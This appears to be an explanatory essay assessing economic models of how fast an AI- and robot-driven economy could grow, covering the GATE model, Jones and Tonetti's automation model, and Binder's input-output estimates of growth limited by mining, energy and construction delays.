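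The model's near-term figures are plainly wrong, as its authors acknowledge. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The economists hosting Empiricrafting's podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* were equally sceptical. The default run also makes it optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, over a hundred times Epoch AI's $200 billion estimate of actual spending on compute. Adding uncertain investors and underinvestment in research lowers this investment from 24 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent.

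Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why real investors spend so much less, including fear of regulation or punitive taxes and doubt about the cost of automating physical work. They still conclude that current investment may well be too low. They leave out the simpler reason that nobody could have supplied $25 trillion worth of chips, data centres and research in one year. In GATE, the planner can always buy that much by paying a premium.

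The loop itself may still be right. Epoch AI recommends the model for its qualitative dynamics and describes its quantitative predictions as much less reliable. *GATE*, the paper that introduced the model, also warns that leaving out progress in other technologies makes the modeled growth too slow.

### Why tasks cannot stand in for suppliers

A task in GATE is work done by a person or an AI, such as inspecting a weld, rather than a product that one firm buys from another. The model has a single final good, which people can consume, install as a machine or turn into chips. It has no intermediate goods, and therefore no tiers of suppliers or limits on a particular supplier's capacity. Having only one good also avoids the problem of changing relative prices, which leads Binder to measure physical output instead of GDP.

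Adjustment costs have to represent everything that goes wrong when an industry expands quickly, including full order books, slow construction and shortages of specialised machines. To double the stock of ordinary capital in a year while replacing what wears out, the planner pays only 38 per cent more than the normal price. Epoch AI assumes much steeper costs for chips because their supply chain is so intricate, and doubling the stock in a year costs about ten times the normal price. This seems a reasonable way to treat chips, but the model counts bearings, transformers, mines and machine tools as ordinary capital, so they face only the small penalty.

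The evidence behind the 38 per cent figure comes from periods of much slower growth. Epoch AI cites estimates from the British economy between 1970 and 2000, which suggest that *a* is one to three years, and another study with values from about 0.1 to 10. When capital grows by 3 per cent a year, the default formula adds less than 5 per cent to its price. The model applies the same curve to growth rates more than twenty times higher. If *a* were 10 years, doubling capital in a year would cost nearly five times the normal price.

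Whatever the parameter, these are limits on cost, so any rate of expansion is possible at some price. The penalty depends only on how fast the total grows, not on which industries have to grow. The optional fixed factor is closer to a limit on quantity, but the Cobb-Douglas form lets labour and capital substitute for it easily. If both grow tenfold while the fixed factor stays the same, output still rises 7.9-fold with μ at 0.1 and fivefold with μ at 0.3, the highest value Epoch AI suggests. An essential metal in fixed supply would hold output much lower until producers found a substitute.

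A less obvious problem is that GATE lets extra labour raise output substantially without extra capital. World capital is worth about $450 trillion, roughly four times annual output. If the planner put all of today's output into ordinary capital, the stock would grow by only about 16 per cent a year. Faster growth requires more output from each dollar of capital, which GATE gets by adding labour. With the same capital, ten times the labour produces 4.5 times the output, and a hundred times the labour produces 20 times the output.

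Some of this is realistic, because many factories run only one shift. But adding digital workers will not get 20 times as much steel from the same furnaces. If the elasticity between capital and labour were 0.61, as it is between tasks, unlimited labour could raise output per dollar of capital only about fivefold. Even with all output reinvested, capital would then take at least about 0.9 years to double. This is close to the estimates from physical production, but partly by coincidence, because world capital includes houses and roads as well as factories.

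The GATE paper acknowledges much of this. It lists possible additions to the model, including complementarity between labour, capital and fixed factors, and between goods that are easier and harder to automate. It also mentions electricity supply and chip manufacturing capacity as possible constraints.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, was impressed by it overall but considered the single, constant ρ a significant limitation. He expects how people and AI complement each other to change as AI improves, and he suspects many of the qualitative results could be fragile if ρ changes over time or varies widely across the economy. The ceiling formula supports his concern about variation. If AI supplies unlimited labour for half the tasks in every part of the economy, workers do not switch tasks, and ρ is −0.65 throughout, the composite can grow at most 2.9-fold. If ρ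 is instead −5 within one half of the economy and remains −0.65 elsewhere, the ceiling for the whole economy falls to 1.7-fold.

Golub also called some of the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a clearer justification of the formula for capital. He disliked the idea that labour accumulates. In his view, software and specialised physical capital accumulate, and people can use them to switch digital workers on and off. The difference is partly one of wording, but his description is more useful for physical production because somebody has to manufacture the specialised capital.

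### Weak links and a slower acceleration

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a production function similar to GATE's but gets far slower growth. It also combines tasks with a CES function, and either machines or people can do each task. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, somewhat below GATE's 0.61, so the tasks that people still do limit total output.

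They support this elasticity with surveys of capital–labour estimates, whose median is typically around 0.5. They also note that these estimates probably overstate how easily one task can replace another. When wages rise, firms also switch some tasks from people to machines, which makes labour look easier to replace than it is within a fixed set of automated tasks. So the right value may be below 0.5, and GATE's value may be too high for the same reason.

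The number of transistors on a chip is about 50 million times what it was in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to owners of computer equipment fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. The falling share suggests that computing mainly works alongside inputs that have improved more slowly.

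Jones and Tonetti fit their model to US data. For private business from 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, grew by 1.2 per cent a year. They split this growth as follows:

productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and any general gains in efficiency. Machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people. Capital's share of income averaged 0.35, so this advantage contributed at least 1.75 points a year to growth, and the baseline must have been slightly negative. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, essentially none of this growth would have occurred.

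In the projections, research creates better machines, and machines take over tasks in research as well as in production. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years and reaches 5 per cent a year or more in every scenario. But it starts very slowly, with output per person only 4 per cent above its previous trend after 20 years and 19 per cent above it after 40. In the GATE run with all three additions, the same 19 per cent gain would take about two years once AI could do 40 per cent of tasks.

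The small difference in elasticity explains little of this gap, which comes mainly from how fast tasks are automated. In the homogeneous version of Jones and Tonetti's model, annual labour productivity growth is 2 times the fraction of remaining human tasks automated each year, compared with 2.54 times in GATE. Their historical figures imply that machines took over roughly 1.5 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, whereas growth of 20 per cent a year in GATE requires about 8 per cent.

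Jones and Tonetti also give a reason why automation pays off gradually. A firm switches a task to machines when they become as cheap as workers, so it saves nothing at first. It gains later, as the machines keep improving faster than workers would. This reasoning fits automation that is as smooth as it was in the past. But if an AI system suddenly became able to do a task at a hundredth of the human cost, the firm would gain immediately.

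The paper's estimates could change considerably. It is very preliminary by its own description, and its measure of past automation comes from asking ChatGPT what fraction of tasks machines did at different dates. The paper describes this measure as the "weak link" in its results and mentions plans to improve it. A larger issue is whether past automation is a good guide to AI. Tractors and spreadsheets each replaced people in a narrow range of tasks, while AI systems now do work across many occupations and improve every few months. An x of 1.5 per cent a year seems too low for cognitive tasks in future, though it may be more accurate for physical work until capable robots are common.

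The disagreement is therefore mostly about the transition. Jones and Tonetti simulate one scenario in which machines eventually do everything and growth becomes explosive, with income reaching infinity in finite time. In another, people keep a small set of tasks forever, and growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. The two paths are almost the same for the first 75 years. Models of an industrial explosion begin with AI and robots already doing all the work, so a slow transition would delay the explosion but not slow it once it started. Once AI and robots do all the work, any weak link would be in materials or parts. Jones and Tonetti's model measures each sector by its value added and, like GATE, does not include suppliers.

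## Estimates from input-output tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, accounts for suppliers using the US government's input-output tables. The tables list about 400 industries separately, so in his calculation extra demand for machinery also raises demand for steel, and for the ore, coal and electricity that steelmakers need. The tables also cover the industries that Forethought's manufacturing ratio leaves out.

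Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used input-output analysis to study how fast industry could remobilise. The growth calculation goes back to von Neumann (1945). *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* considers an economy where producers make goods mainly from other goods and supply chains can loop back on themselves, as the cordless drill's does.

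### A two-good economy

Suppose an economy makes only machines and metal. Each machine contains 0.4 units of metal. Producing one machine a year takes 1.0 machines in machine-making, and producing one unit of metal a year takes 1.5 machines in metal-making. Robots do all the work, nothing wears out and nobody consumes anything.

To make 100 machines a year, this economy needs 100 machines in machine-making. It also needs 40 units of metal a year, which takes another 60 machines. So 160 machines produce 100 new ones a year, and the growth rate is:

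1 / (1.0 + 0.4 × 1.5) = 1/1.6 = 0.625 a year

The economy doubles in 1.1 years, but only if each industry has the right number of machines. If 130 of the 160 machines were in machine-making and only 30 in metal-making, there would be enough metal for 50 new machines a year. Owners would then do best to put new machines into metal-making until the proportions were right.

Now split metal-making into a mine, a smelter and a rolling mill. Each needs 0.5 machines per unit of yearly output and passes everything it makes to the next stage:

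1 / (1.0 + 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)) = 0.625 a year

The chain is two stages deeper, but the economy grows at the same rate. As with the cordless drill, depth affects growth only through the capital it adds, as long as there are no delays between stages. If the mine needed 1.0 machines per unit instead of 0.5, the growth rate would fall to 0.56.

Loops in the chain work the same way. If metal-makers use up 0.1 units of metal for every unit they produce, they need more metal to make that metal, and so on. The total comes to 0.44 units per machine instead of 0.4, and the growth rate is 0.60. Wear is subtracted directly from the growth rate. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, 16 of every 100 new machines are replacements, and growth drops from 0.625 to 0.525.

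### The matrices and their data

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same accounting to 398 industries. It starts from a *material balance*, which says where each industry's output goes:

x = A·x + D·x + B·(dx/dt) + c

Here x is a list of every industry's yearly output, dx/dt is how fast those outputs are growing, and c is household consumption. The other three symbols are matrices, meaning tables of numbers with a row for each good and a column for each industry that uses it:

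- **A** (intermediate inputs) contains the dollars of each good that an industry uses up per dollar of its own output, such as the steel in a car.
- **B** (capital) contains the dollars of each good that it must hold as equipment or buildings per dollar of yearly output, such as the lathes in a workshop.
- **D** (depreciation) contains the dollars of each good that it must buy every year to replace worn-out capital.

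For the maximum growth rate, Binder sets consumption to zero and lets every industry grow at the same rate g. If v is the mix of outputs and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged, the balance becomes:

(I − A − D)·v = g·B·v

or equivalently (I − A − D)⁻¹·B·v = (1/g)·v

The inverse matrix accounts for every stage and loop of the supply chain, including the goods needed for replacements. Multiplying it by B gives the total output the economy must produce to equip one more dollar of capacity in each industry. An *eigenvalue* is a number by which a matrix scales some list of quantities while keeping their proportions the same. The largest eigenvalue here is 1/g, and the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees a corresponding mix in which every output is positive. In the two-good economy, the eigenvalue is 1.6 and the mix is 1 machine to 0.4 units of metal.

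So the growth rate is the inverse of a capital requirement that includes every supplier. *Dynamic intersectoral models with power-law memory* (2017), a paper on extensions of Leontief's growth model, multiplies the same matrices in the other order and calls the product "full incremental capital intensity". The largest eigenvalue is the same in either order.

Binder measures everything in dollars to calculate physical growth, which works because prices act only as units. If metal halved in price in the two-good economy, a machine would contain 0.2 dollars of metal instead of 0.4, but each dollar of metal would take 3.0 machines to produce instead of 1.5. The product of the two numbers would still be 0.6. The dollar figures are inaccurate only where an industry sells a range of products that need different inputs, or charges different buyers different prices for the same thing.

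The numbers in A come from the 2017 tables, the most recent at this level of detail. They list 402 industries, and Binder keeps the 398 that match a product in the same tables. The capital data come from official estimates of the equipment and structures that American businesses own, worth about $27 trillion. Binder adds $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power plants and allocates these to the industries that use them. Depreciation differs by industry because equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year and structures only 2 to 4 per cent.

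### Growth rates by hours of operation

The result depends heavily on how intensively plants run. Running plants for longer hours reduces the equipment needed per unit of output but not the materials, so Binder divides each industry's capital requirement by a utilisation factor and leaves A unchanged. For manufacturers, the factors come from a Census Bureau survey, which accounts for smelters and other plants that already run continuously.

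The table gives growth rates per year if the economy reinvests all its output.

| How plants run | Free labour | Robots and compute priced in | Robots and compute cost 10 times as much | Central labour costs, plus mining costs and delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Emergency: day and night, with normal downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
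| All 168 hours of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots could change tools and repair machines quickly but furnaces would still need maintenance. With mining costs and delays included, the doubling time is then between nine months and 1.2 years.

The emergency row seems the better guide. Binder calculates spare hours for mines and construction firms from working weeks of 46 and 40 hours, which appear to be the hours an average employee works. A mine with several crews runs for much longer, so the bottom row probably overstates how much more existing mines could produce. It also assumes that machines wear out at the same rate however hard they work. Binder estimates that if wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would be about 0.09 lower in the bottom row, but only 0.025 lower in the emergency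 row.

To account for labour, Binder adds robots and data centres to the model as two more industries. A robot costs $30,000 and replaces about four workers who each earn $70,000 a year. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. An industry that now spends 30 cents of each dollar of sales on physical labour would instead need 3 cents of robots and 1.5 cents of data-centre capital.

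In the emergency row, robots and compute add about 8 per cent to the total capital requirement. If they cost ten times as much, they add about 85 per cent, the doubling time rises from 0.88 to 1.5 years, and the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year. Binder's later statement that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly understates this fall. The cost may be more than ten times as high, because the compute figure comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range of that estimate spans four orders of magnitude.

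Binder represents the inputs to a robot as an average of existing industries rather than as a parts list. The average is weighted 40 per cent machinery, 30 per cent electronics, 20 per cent motor vehicles and 10 per cent electrical equipment. This is adequate for estimating the capital needed to produce a robot.

The fastest-growing economy also has a very different mix of industries from the US today. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 per cent of its output, while construction and machinery make up 37 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the US. The rates in the table are for an economy that has already moved to this mix, which takes several years.

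### Reinvesting less

All these rates are for an economy with no consumption. In a balanced economy, reinvesting half of the output left after replacing worn-out capital halves the growth rate. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for this case, for both the economy and consumption. That matches a maximum growth rate of about 0.8 per year, which leaves out mining costs and delays. If the maximum rate were 0.59, reinvesting half would give a doubling time of a little over two years.

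How much people would choose to reinvest is harder to say. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the Ramsey model, in which a planner weighs consumption today against more consumption later:

chosen growth rate = (maximum growth rate − discount rate) / η

The discount rate measures how much less the planner values the future. The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and published estimates of it range roughly from 1 to 2. Without discounting, the planner would reinvest all output if η were 1 and half if it were 2. Binder's example corresponds to an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of about 10 per cent a year. Together, these values lower growth from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, for a doubling time of 2.2 years. A discount rate of 10 per cent is high by ordinary standards, but it could be reasonable if people thought a war or another catastrophe might destroy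 their investments.

Binder suspects that competition would push reinvestment higher. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could both grow at 0.80 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. This gives governments that see each other as rivals a plausible reason to save more than households would like.

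Low saving slows growth more than most of the supply-chain problems Binder tests. The saving rate is also a choice, and a government or a company could raise it much faster than it could open a mine.

### What happens when suppliers become more expensive

Fast growth would force miners to use poorer ore and deeper wells. To represent this, Binder multiplies the capital that a mining industry needs per dollar of output by some factor, then recalculates the growth rate for the whole economy. Before this adjustment, the growth rate is 0.788 a year, which is the unrounded emergency rate with the cost of robots and compute included.

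| Industry whose capital requirement rises | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.751 |
| Coal mining | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.747 | 0.706 |
| Stone, sand and other non-metallic minerals | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.725 | 0.662 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.643 |
| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.410 | 0.233 |
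| All of these together | 0.695 | 0.498 | 0.320 | 0.166 |

The figures imply that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines account for about 0.25 per cent of the total capital requirement. If these mines needed twenty times as much capital, the total would rise by about 5 per cent, so growth would fall by about 5 per cent.

Oil and gas account for about 8 per cent. A twentyfold increase there lowers growth to 0.233, a larger drop than their share would suggest. The extra wells and pipelines also wear out and need replacing, and building them takes energy, which has become more expensive.

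Binder expects increases for metals to be well below twentyfold over the next few doublings. Binder assumes that the capital needed per tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore's metal content. Copper ore now contains about 0.5 per cent copper. If the economy grew tenfold, miners would be working ore with about 0.15 per cent, and copper mining would need 3.3 times as much capital per tonne. The multiples are 1.4 for iron, 4 for nickel and 7 for dysprosium, a rare-earth metal used in heat-resistant magnets. Binder estimates that realistic increases for metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, and by less if manufacturers switched to cheaper materials.

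Further growth could be more difficult. Below about 0.1 per cent, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and the energy needed to extract it may rise by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Binder's table doesn't cover increases nearly this large. If capital requirements for all four metals rose as much as the energy, extending the table in proportion would give growth of about 0.63 for a hundredfold rise and 0.22 for a thousandfold one. Those figures assume that producers keep using just as much copper, which they surely wouldn't at such prices.

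Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that about 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable. Building a second economy of today's size would use 700 to 1,000 billion of them, and an economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion. With fixed recipes, the quantity of oil limits growth, and a model cannot represent that limit by multiplying the cost of extraction. After about one doubling, the economy would have to run on something other than oil.

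Binder therefore replaces fossil fuels with electricity and recalculates the growth rate, again for the emergency case and including the cost of robots and compute. At projected 2030 costs, growth is 0.68 a year with solar panels alone, 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. With batteries at 2023 costs, the rate for solar with storage is 0.37. Four hours of storage would not power an aluminium smelter through the night, so growth would be slower still with a reliable solar grid. Binder also assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel. That is about right for engines, but furnaces already turn much of their fuel into useful heat, so the electrified rates may be too high.

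This affects the 0.59 figure, for which Binder doubles capital requirements in mining and in oil and gas. Binder intends this change to cover both poorer ores and a switch to renewable power, and it lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70 before delays. But 0.70 is close to the result for solar panels without any storage. Binder's later statement that doubling times would be closer to two years than one seems more accurate for an economy that stops burning fossil fuels.

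### How detailed the tables are

The US government records what industries buy in much more detail than what they own. The matrix A has a row and a column for each of 398 industries, or about 158,000 entries. But the capital data cover only about 70 broad industries, so each of the 398 is assigned the figure for the broad industry it belongs to. Copper mines and gravel pits, for example, both belong to "mining, except oil and gas", so they have the same capital per dollar of sales in the estimates.

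Equipment and buildings fall into about 60 types, such as trucks, computers and metalworking machinery. Binder matches each type to one of the 398 products. Where no breakdown is available for an industry, Binder assumes its capital has the same composition as investment in the whole economy.

The inherited figures matter for the mining results above, because a copper mine may well need more capital than the average American mine or quarry. But only a very large error would change the conclusion. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed twice as much capital as Binder assumes, a further twentyfold increase would lower growth to about 0.72 instead of 0.75.

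Binder has also run the calculation with tables that list fewer industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 71 industries to study the transition from today's economy, because solving that problem with 398 takes too long. An international comparison uses 45.

| Industries in the table | Free labour, current use of plants | Robots and compute priced in, current use | Robots and compute priced in, emergency use |
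|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 71 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 45 (OECD data for the US) | 0.54 | not calculated | not calculated |

The finer table gives a higher rate each time. Binder attributes this to the coarse table averaging together different industries, so that the growing economy has to buy from the average producer even if it needs only some of the products.

Suppose the metal industry in the two-good economy sells equal amounts of plain steel and coated sheet for food cans, and both take 1.5 machines per unit. Each unit of coated sheet also needs 0.4 units of paint, and each unit of paint takes 1.5 machines to produce. If machine-makers use only plain steel, a table that lists the two products separately gives the original growth rate of 0.625. A table that combines them assigns 0.2 units of paint to every unit of metal, so the calculated growth rate falls to 0.58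 because it includes paint factories that the economy doesn't need in order to grow.

A finer table can raise or lower the rate. If machine-makers needed only coated sheet, for example, listing the products separately would lower the rate from 0.58 to 0.54. The US results suggest that the goods needed for expansion tend to have simpler supply chains than the consumer goods grouped with them. This pattern must come from what industries buy, including which kinds of equipment, because moving from 71 to 398 industries adds almost no information about how much capital each one needs. Better capital data could also move the rate in either direction.

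The OECD result is weaker evidence about the effect of table size because it differs in other ways too. It uses data for 2018 instead of 2017, takes capital stocks from a different source, and estimates the composition of capital from total investment instead of from each industry's assets. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap between 0.54 and 0.61. Binder attributes the whole gap to the coarser table and expects finer tables to raise the estimate for a typical rich country to about 0.6.

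The same data give rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. Binder leaves out the United Kingdom (0.92), because its capital data look unreliable, and Ireland (1.14), where multinationals report profits from production elsewhere. Differences between countries are therefore larger than the effect of table size. Still, with free labour and current use of plants, every remaining country has a doubling time between 1 and 1.8 years, so the result isn't peculiar to the US.

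### Fixed recipes and a closed economy

The calculation treats the US as a closed economy. This is reasonable for estimating how fast the world could grow, since the world as a whole has no external trade. But it means the model treats parts from Japan or Taiwan as if American factories had made them. Where the US makes little of a product, the model uses the inputs for whatever else that industry makes domestically. Making a dollar's worth of imported advanced chips could require quite different capital from making an average dollar's worth of American electronics.

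Every industry also keeps using the same inputs per unit of output as in 2017, however large it becomes. A car-maker cannot use less steel per car when steel becomes scarce, nor can it save materials by producing at greater volume. The inputs still include staff lunches and office space for workers who are no longer there. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calls this assumption too conservative, and in those respects it is, because a real economy would change its inputs whenever that let it grow faster.

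In other respects, fixed recipes make growth look easier than it would be. The recipes imply that any industry can double its output by doubling its inputs, with no shortage of good sites, ore or specialised tools, except where Binder manually raises costs. They also treat products from the same industry as interchangeable, dollar for dollar, though they keep inputs from different industries in fixed proportions. A robot-maker in the model can't replace electronics with machinery, but it can meet its whole need for machinery with whatever machines are available.

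## How delays along the supply chain slow growth

In the two-good economy, every new machine started work as soon as it left the workshop, but real factories take months or years to build. Forethought argues that an industrial explosion would be slower than the growth in AI capabilities before it, partly because building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system.

The faster an economy grows, the more growth it loses when capital sits idle. At a continuous growth rate of 0.03 a year, leaving $100 of steel idle for a year forgoes about $3 of growth. At 0.8 a year, the loss is about $123.

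### Growth with a single delay

Suppose an economy makes one good, which also serves as its capital. Each unit of working capital K produces k units a year, owners reinvest everything and nothing wears out. New output starts work T years after it is made, so working capital grows by:

dK/dt (now) = k · K (T years ago)

If the economy grows steadily at a rate g, working capital T years ago was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT), and dK/dt equals g·K. Dividing both sides by K gives:

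g = k · e^(−gT)

Since g appears on both sides, the simplest way to solve the equation is to try values. With k = 0.8 and a delay of one year, g = 0.49 works because 0.8 × e^(−0.49) ≈ 0.49.

| Delay | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Share of all capital still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.9 years | 0% |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 26% |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years | 39% |
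| 2 years | 0.38 | 1.8 years | 53% |

A two-year delay roughly halves the growth rate, from 0.8 to 0.38 per year. The delay would reduce growth much more if its effect stayed as large as it is in an economy growing at 0.8, but the effect shrinks as growth slows, so the rate falls no further than 0.38.

Delays also reduce the benefit of better factories. Suppose k rises tenfold, from 0.8 to 8. Without a delay, the doubling time falls from ten months to one. With a two-year delay, it falls only from 22 months to eight. In general, a 1 per cent increase in k raises the growth rate g by 1/(1 + gT) per cent, where T is the delay. When delays are long, the growth rate rises only about as fast as the logarithm of k. Running plants day and night or managing them better therefore speeds growth less if construction remains slow.

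Forethought argues that mines with three-year build times could still double every year. According to the formula, if all capital took three years to build, annual doubling would require k to be 0.693 × 8, or about 5.5. Each dollar of working capital would have to produce $5.50 of new capital a year, compared with $0.69 if there were no delay. At today's productivity, capital could not double every year if all of it took as long to build as a mine.

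The formula assumes that owners keep starting new factories before they know whether the last ones are profitable. If they waited to find out, delays could slow growth further. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that investors in AI computing are more likely to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns after each. If factory owners only doubled capacity at each step, and needed a year to build and six months to judge the results, growth could not exceed 0.693/1.5, or 0.46 a year, however productive the factories were. With tenfold steps, the ceiling would be about 1.5 a year, which would hardly limit growth.

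### Delays at different stages

A supply chain has many delays, and they hold up different amounts of value. The formula for one good extends to this case:

g = k / (s₁·e^(gT₁) + s₂·e^(gT₂) + …)

Each s is a share of the value of new capital, and each T is the time from committing that value to putting the finished capital to work. When the delays are short compared with the doubling time, together they slow growth about as much as a single delay equal to their value-weighted average.

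Suppose a mine contributes $5 of the value of a $100 machine, parts makers $35 and the machine builder $60. Each of the three stages takes three months. The mine's $5 is tied up for all three stages, the parts makers' $35 for two and the builder's $60 for one. The table shows what happens if one stage takes a year longer, with k at 0.8.

| Stage that takes a year longer | Value it holds up | Average delay | Growth rate per year |
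|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.36 years | 0.63 |
| Mine | $5 | 0.41 years | 0.61 |
| Parts makers | $40 | 0.76 years | 0.51 |
| Machine builder | $100 | 1.36 years | 0.44 |

An extra year of delay at the machine builder's works cuts the growth rate by almost a third, while the same delay at the mine barely changes it. A deeper supply chain therefore slows growth when each stage takes time, even if the chain needs no extra capital, but delays near the raw materials slow it much less than delays near the end.

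The average delay becomes misleading when one delay lasts for several doublings. If 99 per cent of a factory's value waits six months and 1 per cent waits ten years, the average delay is only 0.6 years, which suggests a growth rate of 0.57. The actual rate is 0.42. At that rate, a dollar committed ten years in advance could otherwise have grown to $67, so committing even 1 per cent of the value that early has a large cost. Mineral exploration is probably the nearest real example, as one of Forethought's commenters allowed a decade or more for it. But mining is only about 4 per cent of the supply chain for investment goods in Binder's data, and exploration is a small part of the cost of mining.

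### Binder's estimates

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* applies the same reasoning to 398 industries. Binder multiplies the requirement for each capital good by e^(gT) and solves for the growth rate as before, repeating the calculation until the input and output rates match. He uses one delay for structures, which make up about half of capital requirements by value, and another for everything else. The growth rates below assume emergency use of plants and include the cost of robots and compute.

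| Delay for equipment | No delay for structures | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 years | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 years | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Even in the slowest case, the economy doubles in 1.5 years, consistent with Binder's later statement that an economy with construction delays would still double in well under two years. The industry detail makes little difference here. If half the value is in structures, the one-good formula gives growth rates of 0.65 for delays of 0.5 and 0.1 years and 0.44 for delays of 2 and 0.5 years, close to Binder's 0.66 and 0.46.

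The delays in the table are shorter than construction times because builders commit materials gradually, from the foundations at the start to the last machines at the end. Binder therefore counts about half the construction time. Most factories take one to two years to build, which gives structure delays of 0.5 to 1 year and, with 0.1 years for equipment, growth of 0.66 to 0.59. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could routinely finish in three to six months. The main estimate of 0.59, which combines delays with doubled mining costs, doesn't depend on such speeds. It assumes six months for structures, or roughly a one-year build, and one month for equipment.

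Two simplifications in Part 1 partly offset each other. Binder applies no delay to replacements for worn-out capital, which slightly overstates growth. The capital data already include the cost of waiting at ordinary interest rates, so applying the full delay counts that cost twice and slightly understates growth.

Delays also slow the shift towards heavy industry. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, delays increase the time utilities output takes to first double from 2.4 years to about four.

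Binder later replaced the two general delays with separate ones for each industry, covering production, shipping, construction and commissioning (the time between installing equipment and getting useful output from it). Iron and steel take three days to make, aluminium and cement take a week, and most manufactured goods take one to three weeks. Advanced chips take 90 days to pass through a factory. For capital goods, Binder allows three months for a power transformer, nine to 12 months for an aircraft and a year for a ship. Nineteen industries, including chipmaking, metals and refining, also have a commissioning delay.

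Most of these delays are too short to slow growth much. At a growth rate of 0.68 a year, 90 days in a chip factory adds about 18 per cent to the effective cost of the inputs used at the start. Binder gets this rate using the detailed delays, shortened to allow for AI and robots. The simpler method, with delays of 0.5 and 0.1 years, gives a slightly lower rate of 0.66.

### How far AI could shorten the delays

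To get the shortened delays, Binder removes all regulatory and administrative time and assumes that physical work everywhere goes as fast as the fastest demonstrated examples. Production (outside farming and forestry) and commissioning become about three times as fast, and shipping becomes 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Some processes can only be shortened so far, because concrete still has to harden, furnace linings have to cure and a new chip factory needs a learning period before it produces working chips reliably.

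Leaving regulation out of a model changes steady growth less than one might expect. A firm waiting for a permit may own land and drawings but has bought very little steel, so the wait ties up almost no value. Firms could also apply for permits years ahead. Regulation would slow growth more if officials capped the number of projects they approved each year or halted half-built ones.

Design should be easier to speed up than construction. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by someone who works on chip yields, suggests AI could speed up the planning and design of chip factories about tenfold.

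The fastest builds on record are a weaker guide to how quickly a whole economy could build. One favoured project can hire the best crews and get its equipment ahead of other customers, but projects cannot all do this at once. Still, if the equipment delay is 0.1 years, increasing the structure delay from three months to a year only lengthens the doubling time from 12 to 14 months.

### What to do about order backlogs

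Binder counts production time but not order backlogs, reasoning that growth depends on how long a product takes to make rather than how long orders wait in a queue. The model therefore uses three months for a power transformer, although customers wait much longer, and also excludes backlogs for aircraft and ships.

Transformer delivery times have grown far more than production times could have. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times* reports that they rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to an average of 120 weeks in 2024. In the second quarter of 2025, according to Power Magazine, the average was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. For 2026, Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest,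 while pv magazine USA (2026) cites waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

Building a transformer is unlikely to have taken 70 weeks longer in 2024 than in 2021, so most of the increase in delivery time must be queueing. Production is only part of the remaining time. *Reducing Lead Time for Electrical Switchgear* explains that the delivery time for custom-made equipment includes engineering, detailed drawings and procurement, as well as fabrication and delivery. Most of that work happens before anyone has committed much metal.

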